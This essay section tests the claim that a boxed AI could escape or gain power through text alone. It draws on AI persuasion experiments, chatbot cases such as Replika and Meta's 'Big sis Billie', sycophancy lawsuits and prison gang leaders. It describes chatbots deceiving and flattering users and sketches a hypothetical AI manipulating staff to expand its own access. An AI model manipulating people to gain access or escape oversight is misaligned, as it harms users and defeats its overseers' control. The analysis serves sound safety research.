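Controlled experiments test far more people and randomly assign who talks to the persuader. Most of them measure opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Their ratings moved an average of 9.4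 points towards the model's side compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This instruction was 27% more persuasive than telling a model to be as persuasive as it could, while telling it to appeal to the reader's moral values was less persuasive than either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. But David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", and telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive.

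Rand also worked with Hause Lin and others on a study of voters that appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American part, in which 2,306 citizens said before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on people who didn't. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so this knowledge does not make people immune. The experiments measured voting intentions, and a change in what people say they intend may not change how they vote.

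Neither study compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Early systems had no clear advantage over people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a 2023 review of 121 experiments that found AI and human communicators equally good at changing attitudes. By 2026, AI had a clear advantage in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of people in arguments about ten British policies. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

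| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to the AI. None of the 275 crowd workers and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

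The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it was as persuasive as the coached champion debaters. This is one of the few direct tests of how much a narrower channel weakens an AI. The restriction cut the length of its messages by more than 80% but reduced its effect on opinion by only about 30%.

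Whether readers felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This supports the any-channel argument's premise that people can't reliably recognise harmful outputs, but only for casual readers. These readers had no financial incentive to find the truth, whereas a company can pay its gatekeeper to check claims.

A gatekeeper may also be harder to persuade if she believes the system has an agenda. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

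### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Much less of the effect remains after longer gaps. In September 2026, the researchers who had tested AI against debaters and canvassers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a small lasting effect is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers want to hear.

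The fading of persuasive effects matters little if the system needs only one irreversible decision, such as a gatekeeper's agreement to connect it to the network. It is a bigger obstacle to a plan that depends on many people cooperating for years. But an AI that people consult every day can renew its influence daily, and these studies did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

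### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that this was its aim. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who finished the process. The signing rate among people the model tried to persuade was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

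More demanding requests had smaller effects. In the first experiment, participants could also give away part of a bonus payment, and the conversation raised the average gift by 8p. In another task, they could raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and the conversation added 2.3 clicks. The increase in clicks was no longer statistically significant when a single petition about child poverty was excluded.

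The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their views but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18, but with only eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. An AI that is good at winning arguments may therefore not be equally good at getting people to do things.

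The models changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but won signatures mostly from people who already had. A gatekeeper firmly against releasing an AI resembles the first group, who were harder to move to action. An employee who already likes the system and has been meaning to give it access to the shared calendar is an easier target.

In a 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or Claude for about ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude increased it by about 21p. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later,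 neither earlier conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

The canvassers had to work in text, though their work normally also depends on voice and physical presence. The result is relevant to the many AI systems that communicate through text, but it doesn't show that Claude would beat the same canvassers in person.

The researchers paid people to take part in all these experiments, and they warn that it may be hard to hold anyone's attention for so long outside a paid survey. This is a serious problem for a political campaign that hopes to reach millions of voters, but a much smaller one for a boxed AI, because the company pays its gatekeeper to read what the system writes.

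### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuasion, but their prediction covers only this outcome. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that it applies particularly to teams of humans, especially teams with simple automated tools.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes the original essay's reason for stressing self-interest. Some tests of AI persuasion only ask subjects whether they believe a claim, so the subjects lose nothing by being persuaded. In others they lose little, as in one test where people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. By this standard, signing a petition you agree with or giving 21p to Save the Children doesn't count as acting against your self-interest, since a donor may be glad to have given.

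*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test. In its main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for being right. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers lost money if their partner talked them into a wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

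When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a paid human argued for it. Some would have got those questions wrong anyway, so these figures overstate how often persuasion succeeded. But Claude's misleading arguments did reduce accuracy compared with working alone, and Claude's ten-point lead over the human persuaders is substantial.

The quiz still doesn't refute the prediction, because the human persuaders were online workers without particular training. The quiz takers also never knowingly gave up anything. They wanted the right answer and were wrong about which one it was. This probably should count as acting against their own interest, since most victims of fraud also believe they are helping themselves, but it depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor mean. Even so, it is much easier to get people to choose the wrong answer to a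 trivia question than to get them to hand over their savings.

Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. This is encouraging, but the design required Claude to mislead people about half the time, so they could discover its unreliability much faster than they would with a system that made only one bad proposal, after many good ones.

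*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the prediction baseless and says events are already falsifying it. It cites a study of debates, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans most of the time when it had personal details about its opponents. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. But the study didn't test whether GPT-4 could get people to harm themselves, and the suicide cases include no comparison with trained humans. The later contests with debaters and canvassers are much better evidence. They refute the broader claim that AI can't beat trained people at persuasion in text, but Narayanan and Kapoor didn't make that claim.

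A fair test of their actual prediction would need experienced persuaders, such as sales staff or negotiators, working in teams with search engines and prepared notes. The request would have to be one that causes the listener a meaningful loss and that she would regret granting once she knew all the facts. Researchers could adapt the quiz by raising the stakes to a day's wages and having every persuader argue only for wrong answers. If an AI then beat the professionals by ten points, and did so again with other choices that carry a meaningful loss, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Ethics committees would rightly forbid experiments with much higher stakes, so researchers may never be able to test the most extreme version of the claim in a controlled experiment.

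A test of the prediction also has to limit the tools the humans may use. In the experiments with debaters, nobody could paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that this held the humans back. But they also regard AI as a tool that extends human ability. If a human team may copy the best chatbot's suggestions, it can always at least match the chatbot, except perhaps in speed, so no result could count against the prediction. The phrase "simple automated tools" suggests that they meant something more modest.

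Even if the prediction is right, an AI could still persuade as well as trained humans, and skilled fraudsters persuade people to give away large sums. Fraudsters can hold only so many conversations at once, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study of expert persuaders that AI could remove the shortage of human labour that has limited scams and targeted manipulation.

### Larger, newer and far stronger models

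Larger models persuade more, but the gains are modest. In the *Science* study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. If that trend continued, a gain of ten points would take roughly two million times as much computing power.

Later training can matter more than size, so a company can't assume that a small model is a weak persuader. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people 11.8 points, while a version from the previous August, thought to be the same size, moved them 8.6. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues then used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older GPT-4o.

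Newer models also seem to be more persuasive, though studies are hard to compare because they use different issues and instructions. The models that beat the debaters and canvassers included several from 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best. In the 2023 review, by contrast, humans and AI performed equally well. But even the 2026 models moved opinions by only about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

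Defenders of the any-channel argument can reply that these experiments tell us little about an AI far more capable than today's. The models tested argue much as people do, only faster and with more facts. A far stronger system might study how a particular person thinks and search for words that would make that person behave in a chosen way. Its success rate might not follow the trend seen in weaker models.

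The *Science* study tested whether models were more persuasive when given information about the people they were trying to persuade, including their age, their politics and their own explanation of their views. This information increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points. Personalization has therefore helped very little so far, which counts somewhat against the idea that controlling a person depends mainly on having a detailed model of her. But a few survey answers give little information about anyone. A system that had read ten years of an employee's email would have far more, and a stronger system might make better use of it.

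The reply is right that failures by weaker systems can't rule out success by a stronger one. But today's results are then weak evidence about far stronger systems in general, so its defenders can't treat a 13-point change of opinion as a sign that total control is coming. They need a separate reason to think a system could find the right words for a given reader. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by setting each new generation of models the same hard task, such as persuading people to give up a day's wages for nothing. If success rose only slowly from one generation to the next, a sudden leap to controlling careful readers would look less likely. A steep rise would give a company good reason to stop relying on a human gatekeeper.

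## Chatbot conversations that led people to act

Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into ruinous acts, so the evidence about such acts comes from courts, lawsuits, journalism and the companies' own logs. Most of these cases became public because something had gone badly wrong, and so they are not a fair sample of chatbot use. They also vary widely in how much has been proved.

### The intruder at Windsor Castle

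On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he later pleaded guilty. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence, and his findings in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) make this the best-established case of its kind.

Three weeks before the break-in, Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one named Sarai. He told it he was an assassin. When he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and on 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. The chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. It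 replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but two thought the chatbot had probably made things worse. One said Chail's loneliness and depression left him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. The prosecution's expert thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Chail himself said that joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

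But Chail had the plan before the conversations began. Hilliard found that Chail had thought of it earlier in 2021, before he became ill, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. Chail bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

The chatbot also seems to have helped stop him. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that Chail remembered this in the castle grounds and abandoned his plan. The chatbot encouraged the attack on some days and argued against his death on others. That would be hard to explain if it had been working towards any goal, but easier if it was a program that replied warmly to whatever he had just typed.

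### A journey to New York

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, set off to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he had met on Facebook Messenger and believed was a real woman. He had never fully regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. This account comes from a Reuters investigation, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), which drew on the chat transcripts and interviews with his family.

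Wongbandue's first message was just the letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot began to flirt with him. He invited it to visit him. It later said it had feelings for him and proposed coming that weekend, but he offered to travel instead. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it said it was, then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. He fell on the way to the station that evening and died three days later.

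The conversation mattered more here than in Chail's case, because Wongbandue had no other reason to make the trip. His wife pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city. The whole transcript, including his own messages, runs to about a thousand words, which is a few thousand bits at Shannon's rates. This very narrow channel was enough to persuade him to go despite the pleas of everyone around him. His family could see that he was making a mistake but could not overrule him, whereas an employee's colleagues usually can.

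The chatbot gained nothing from the journey, and it had not singled him out. When a Reuters reporter tried Meta's personas four months after the death, they again suggested meeting in person and said they were real. Horwitz found that Meta's internal guidelines did not restrict either behaviour, and current and former employees told him that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on keeping people engaged. If the conversation served anyone's aim, it was Meta's aim of keeping people talking. Meta declined to comment on the death.

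### Harassment by document

In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI over the behaviour of her former boyfriend. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) summarises her complaint, which contains allegations, not findings. She says ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. She also says he used its GPT-4o model to write false, clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

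If the complaint is accurate, the chatbot helped the man write the reports as well as encouraging him. She says GPT-4o let him produce long, authoritative-looking documents, more of them and faster than he otherwise could have, though a vindictive man could have written one such report himself. Her own caution could not protect her because he, not she, was reading the chatbot's output. But he chose the target, and nothing in the allegations suggests that GPT-4o wanted anything from either of them.

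### People who let a chatbot decide

Most people who act on a chatbot's words never appear in court or in the news. The largest study of them, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The tool describes groups of similar conversations, so the study reports patterns rather than individual stories. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, which gave them access few outsiders have but also meant the company was studying its own product.

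Users in one group asked Claude to write their romantic messages for them, and a single conversation could run from 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and the users appeared to send the messages with little or no change. Across the study, some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them.

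Another group of users addressed the AI as "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions, including financial ones. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these users kept formal authority over their lives but gave the AI much of the real authority. Such users would be very helpful to a system pursuing a goal. But Sharma and colleagues describe people offering control to a chatbot, rather than a chatbot working to obtain it.

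### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested publicly, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. The press covered the dispute widely, so the outcome can be confirmed without a court ruling.

Of these cases, this one looks most like a system gaining something through conversation, because the result would have served a model that aimed to stay in use. However, GPT-4o's agreeable manner would have attracted supporters whether or not the model had any preference about being withdrawn. It also gained no new permissions, and OpenAI could still withdraw it again.

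The episode does suggest a way for AI systems to gain influence without seeking it. Companies tend to keep the models that people like, and people may like models that influence them. In feedback from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average. Developers use people's preferences in training, so they could strengthen this behaviour even if neither people nor the AI planned it. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

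This process is slower than the one the any-channel argument describes, and developers can interrupt it by changing what they reward, though they would have to accept a product that some users like less.

### The lawsuits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the complaints and found that they share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so the suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

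The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT has promoted or assisted violence and suicide, or failed to discourage them, and has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also say OpenAI used sycophantic replies and imitated emotion to make people dependent.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities. Someone who consults nobody else has no second source to check advice against, so bad advice is harder to spot. If a court found that ChatGPT regularly did what Arizona alleges, that would matter more to the any-channel argument than another example of flattery.

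Florida had sued first, in June. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It cites chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas also sued OpenAI later in October, Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*.

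A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations found that the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to the trade publication PPC Land's account of the Florida suit. This is consistent with sycophancy but doesn't prove it, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions. A fair test would compare the chatbot's answers with the correct ones. OpenAI's acknowledgement in 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic is better evidence.

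*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) gives OpenAI's fullest answer. The company says no system can be perfect, but that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also told reporters that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures may well be right, but we can infer very little from an average about the few users who talk to a chatbot for hours.

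The suits mostly describe a carelessly made product rather than a system with its own aims. However, the complaints also cite AI agents that allegedly committed computer crimes, and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

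Even if the states win, the case might settle less about causation than people expect, because a court could find that OpenAI misled customers about safety without deciding whether any conversation caused a particular act.

### Small shares of a billion people

Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for their potential to disempower someone, because they usually couldn't see what the user did next. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, the most common severe problem. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones.

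More than a billion people now use AI. If a billion of them had one conversation a week, and the rates for Claude held for every chatbot, about 3.3 million conversations each week would involve severely vulnerable users, and up to a million could badly distort somebody's beliefs. The rates may differ for other chatbots, and one person can account for many conversations, but the totals would be large even if these estimates were ten times too high.

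A large number of users also produces coincidences. Suppose that one person in 10,000 does something drastic each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion users, that is 100,000 people. If a tenth of them tell a chatbot their plans first, and it replies in its usual agreeable way, there will be 10,000 alarming transcripts a year even if chatbots caused none of these acts.

Now suppose that chatbots push another 5,000 people into drastic acts, on top of the 10,000 who would have acted anyway. A third of the 15,000 transcripts would then record a conversation that made the difference. That would be a terrible toll, but a transcript picked at random would still be more likely to come from someone who would have acted anyway. Reading more transcripts wouldn't show how many of the acts chatbots had caused. Researchers would need a comparison, such as the rate of harm among similar people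 who used a less agreeable version of the same chatbot. They would also have to count the people whom a chatbot talked out of a drastic act, and those cases rarely make the news.

The details of a single case can still help show whether a chatbot caused someone to act. Chail bought his crossbow before his first chat, whereas Wongbandue got his destination from the chatbot. Both men's states of mind made them easier to influence, but a chatbot can cause a person to act even if someone less vulnerable would not have.

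#### One reader or a billion

The number of people who use chatbots gives the any-channel argument some support. A chatbot with a billion users could recruit a thousand people by persuading only one user in a million. Bostrom thought that one accomplice would probably be enough. The chatbot wouldn't have to persuade careful people if it could find users who were lonely, confused or already inclined to help.

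A boxed system that can talk to only one employee can't use this route, because it can't search a billion people for the most receptive. The company picks the reader, and can choose someone in good health who discusses the output with colleagues. A public chatbot holds its conversations separately, so to turn a thousand sympathetic users into useful helpers, it would need some way to pursue the same plan across all those conversations. None of the cases contains any sign of this.

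### What a case for the stronger claim would look like

These cases are good evidence that text can influence drastic acts, at least among vulnerable people, but much weaker evidence that a system can use text to gain power. Chail chose the Queen as his target long before he met Sarai, although he wrote in his journal that the chatbot told him the Queen would be at a castle. Big sis Billie steered Wongbandue towards a meeting that could not happen. Nobody in either case gave a chatbot money, a password or a new permission.

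*AI psychosis* is a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened by 2025. The surprise supports their view that technology affects society in ways nobody foresees. AI psychosis also fits poorly with the idea of a system that chooses its words for their distant effects, because such a system would have little reason to drive its users into a crisis that brings in doctors, police and lawyers.

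A more telling case would probably involve no tragedy. Suppose a company's AI system tells an employee that a shared login would save her an hour a day, and tells her manager that the same login would improve security. Neither had considered the idea. When the manager refuses, the system switches from security to an argument about cost. It gets the login, uses it to read the budget, and recommends a project that needs still more access. Investigators would see that the system gave different people different arguments for the same access, and that each gain in access helped it get the next.

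They would still have to rule out an innocent explanation, because a login might save time. They could test this by offering copies of the system other ways to save the same hour, including some that gave it no extra access. If the copies kept recommending the login even when another option was clearly better for the company, access itself would appear to be their aim. The case would be stronger if the employee was well, knew the system might be seeking access, and had a good reason to refuse.

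Lawsuits and news reports are unlikely to uncover cases like this, because few people complain about a useful assistant that asked for a login the way families complain about a death. The lack of public cases is therefore only modest evidence that they don't happen. AI companies are better placed to look, since they hold the logs. They could use the method that Sharma and colleagues used to find disempowered users to search for conversations in which a model's advice repeatedly increased its own access, and to check whether users later found that the access had been necessary.

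## Leaders who directed organisations from prison

Vinge imagined a captive who talks his way out of a locked house by giving helpful advice. Some real prisoners have given orders that thousands of people outside followed, even while guards confined and watched them. These prisoners are the closest human parallel to a boxed AI, but they are a biased sample, because few people write about the far larger number of prisoners who command nobody.

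### The Primeiro Comando da Capital

A handful of inmates founded the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) in a São Paulo prison in 1993, the year after police killed 111 prisoners at another prison, Carandiru. By 2018 it had about 29,000 members and controlled more than 135 prisons in the state. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) analyses internal documents that police seized from two PCC officials in 2012. The PCC's top leaders, most of them in a single prison, had final authority over the whole organisation, including its drug trade on the streets.

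The PCC's leaders sent out orders as short circulars. One from January 2012 told everyone who owed the PCC money for drugs to pay by 20 February or face automatic suspension. The passage that Lessing and Denyer Willis quote is about 100 words long in translation, or between 330 and 715 bits at Shannon's rates. The order could be this short because the PCC already had lists of debtors and an official in charge of discipline in each region, and its members knew what a suspension was.

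A first suspension for debt lasted 15 to 20 days, and the only violent punishment among the 203 in the documents was an execution. These mild penalties worked largely because the PCC kept good records. A member who arrived at a new prison had to report his past punishments, and local leaders could check what he told them, so even a short suspension could damage his reputation for a long time. Researchers disagree about whether members obey mainly because they share the PCC's values or because they fear it.

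Not everyone obeyed. Of 63 people expelled over debts, 27 had fled their home towns. About a third of the outstanding debt disappeared from the books around the time of the circular, and Lessing and Denyer Willis suspect that the leaders had written it off.

In May 2006 the PCC attacked police, banks and public transport in São Paulo while inmates rioted in more than 90 prisons. The city came to a standstill for four days, and the attacks stopped only after officials met the PCC's leader, known as Marcola. The PCC also banned unauthorised killings in the poor districts where it had influence, which contributed to a fall of about 75% in the state's homicide rate.

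But the PCC is a poor example of a narrow channel. It kept its prisons supplied with mobile phones, and jailed leaders used conference calls to judge disputes on the outside. The case shows how much power a prisoner can have when he can easily talk to people outside, not what he could do with a few sentences a month.

### The Mexican Mafia

California's Mexican Mafia is far smaller. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *An Odd Case in Governance* (2011), put its membership at perhaps 150 to 300, yet it taxes hundreds of street gangs, many of them larger than itself, at 10% to 30% of their revenue. Skarbek explains in *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011) that it can do this because it substantially controls inmates in the Los Angeles county jails, where street dealers expect to end up. In return for the tax, it enforces deals and settles disputes that dealers can't take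 to court.

The Mexican Mafia's leaders issued their best-known order in September 1993. According to *Counterproductive Punishment* (Lessing, 2016), they called mass meetings of street gangs, banned drive-by shootings, demanded loyalty and taxed drug profits. One gang, MS, openly refused to pay but gave in as reprisals escalated. The Mexican Mafia's influence is largely limited to Latino gangs in Southern California, because the state's prison gangs divide along racial lines.

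Some of the Mexican Mafia's channels are very narrow. The Los Angeles Times' *Authorities arrest dozens in probe of Mexican Mafia control* (2018) describes "kites", containers holding handwritten notes that inmates pass from cell to cell on long strings. Prosecutors also accused a lawyer of using attorney-client privilege to hide messages. The U.S. Attorney's Office's press release *Federal Racketeering Indictment Targets Mexican Mafia Control of Inmates and Drug Trafficking* also alleges that he carried messages to members in several prisons, including ADX Florence, the most secure federal prison.

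These channels are getting wider. In the interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek says wardens have told him that mobile phones undermine everything they do to suppress the gangs. But the Mexican Mafia was already taxing the streets in 1993, when few people anywhere had a mobile phone.

### Öcalan's call to disband

Abdullah Öcalan founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought the Turkish state for more than four decades. Turkey has held him on the island of İmralı since 1999. On 27 February 2025, the Kurdish politician Ahmet Türk read out a statement in Istanbul in which Öcalan told the PKK to end its insurgency and disband. Its leadership declared a ceasefire within days, according to Dawn's *Outlawed Kurdish PKK says will disband, end armed struggle*. ANF's *PKK Final Declaration* (2025) records that 232 delegates met in early May, decided to dissolve the PKK, and put Öcalan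 in charge of carrying out the decision.

This is the most impressive of the three cases for the any-channel argument, because a single public statement led an armed group to vote to dissolve itself. Öcalan had no obvious way to punish anyone who refused. His authority came mostly from having founded the organisation and led it for two decades before his capture.

However, Öcalan's gatekeepers wanted his message to get out. OSW's *Turkey PKK's historic decision to disband* (2025) explains that the Turkish government had been negotiating with the PKK through a legal pro-Kurdish party, and had made the PKK's dissolution a condition for continuing the talks. If Öcalan had written a call to fight on, the government would presumably have blocked it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many PKK commanders already wanted to stop fighting and were waiting for someone with enough authority to call for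 it.

Turkey regards the Kurdish-led administration in Syria as an extension of the PKK, but Bianet's *PKK declares disbandment ending four decade armed insurgency against Turkey* reports that the administration said his call didn't apply to it.

Carrying out the decision has also taken much longer than making it. In October 2026 the PKK said that its last fighters had left Turkey, but The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) notes that there was still no independently verified count of fighters or weapons. The two sides were arguing over Öcalan's freedom and what the PKK would get for disarming. Euronews (2026) reported in December that Turkey was starting to take practical steps to disarm the group, 21 months after Öcalan's statement. The statement had led to a quick decision, but disarmament depended on a bargain that Öcalan couldn't settle just by issuing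 statements from İmralı.

### Why people outside obey

A Los Angeles sheriff's sergeant once testified that street gangsters obey the Mexican Mafia because they know they will eventually go to prison and answer to it there. Lessing turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. In its simplest form, which ignores anything the gang can do to help or hurt a dealer on the street, the most that a dealer will pay in tax is:

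maximum tax = p × D

Here p is his chance of going to prison, and D is how much worse, in dollars, prison would be for him as the gang's enemy than as its friend. If p is 60% and D is $10,000, he will pay up to $6,000. If p falls to 5%, he will pay up to $500, and someone certain to stay out of prison will pay nothing.

The length of the leader's message doesn't appear in this formula. He needs enough words to say what he wants and a way to show that the order is genuine. The PCC told its bookkeepers never to record an expulsion without a summary from the central leadership. Much of the threat behind an order comes from the state, which arrests people and sends them to prisons the gang controls.

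Lessing's model therefore predicts that mass arrests will strengthen a gang that is already strong inside prison, unless police mainly arrest the people who obey it. In California, São Paulo and El Salvador, the share of the population in prison roughly quadrupled over about two decades, and prison gangs gained great power on the streets. Lessing doesn't claim to have proved that one caused the other, partly because a gang's power is hard to measure. In 2002, for example, Brazilian officials declared the PCC "a failed and dismantled organization", but four years later it shut down São Paulo.

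Followers also obey because they expect each other to. A former drug boss in Rio de Janeiro told Lessing that a lieutenant could try to overthrow a jailed leader, but that half of his 30 employees would kill him for it. If all the followers expect the others to obey, the leader doesn't have to persuade each of them. A short order is enough to coordinate them, and anyone who refuses will be alone. The same order would achieve nothing among people who didn't already expect each other to obey.

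Being able to send messages from prison doesn't create such expectations by itself. Skarbek notes that South Carolina's much smaller prison system has no dominant gangs like California's, and that women's prisons have no gangs. In his view, gangs form in large, diverse prison populations that officials don't govern well. The gang leaders gained power by providing order to people who needed it, and only then could they exercise that power through notes and phone calls.

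### What tighter restrictions achieved

São Paulo tried to neutralise the PCC's leaders by moving them to other prisons, but the transfers helped them set up new branches across Brazil. Isolating leaders has had mixed results. An early draft by Lessing describes US gang leaders who divided up territory, taxed drug profits and ordered killings, often from maximum-security lockdown.

In March 2012, jailed gang leaders in El Salvador agreed to a truce in exchange for concessions, which included moving the top leaders out of isolation and letting them have mobile phones. The national homicide rate fell by 60%. The leaders' orders plainly mattered, but easier communication with their gangs may have helped them enforce the truce, so the case doesn't show what they could have done from isolation.

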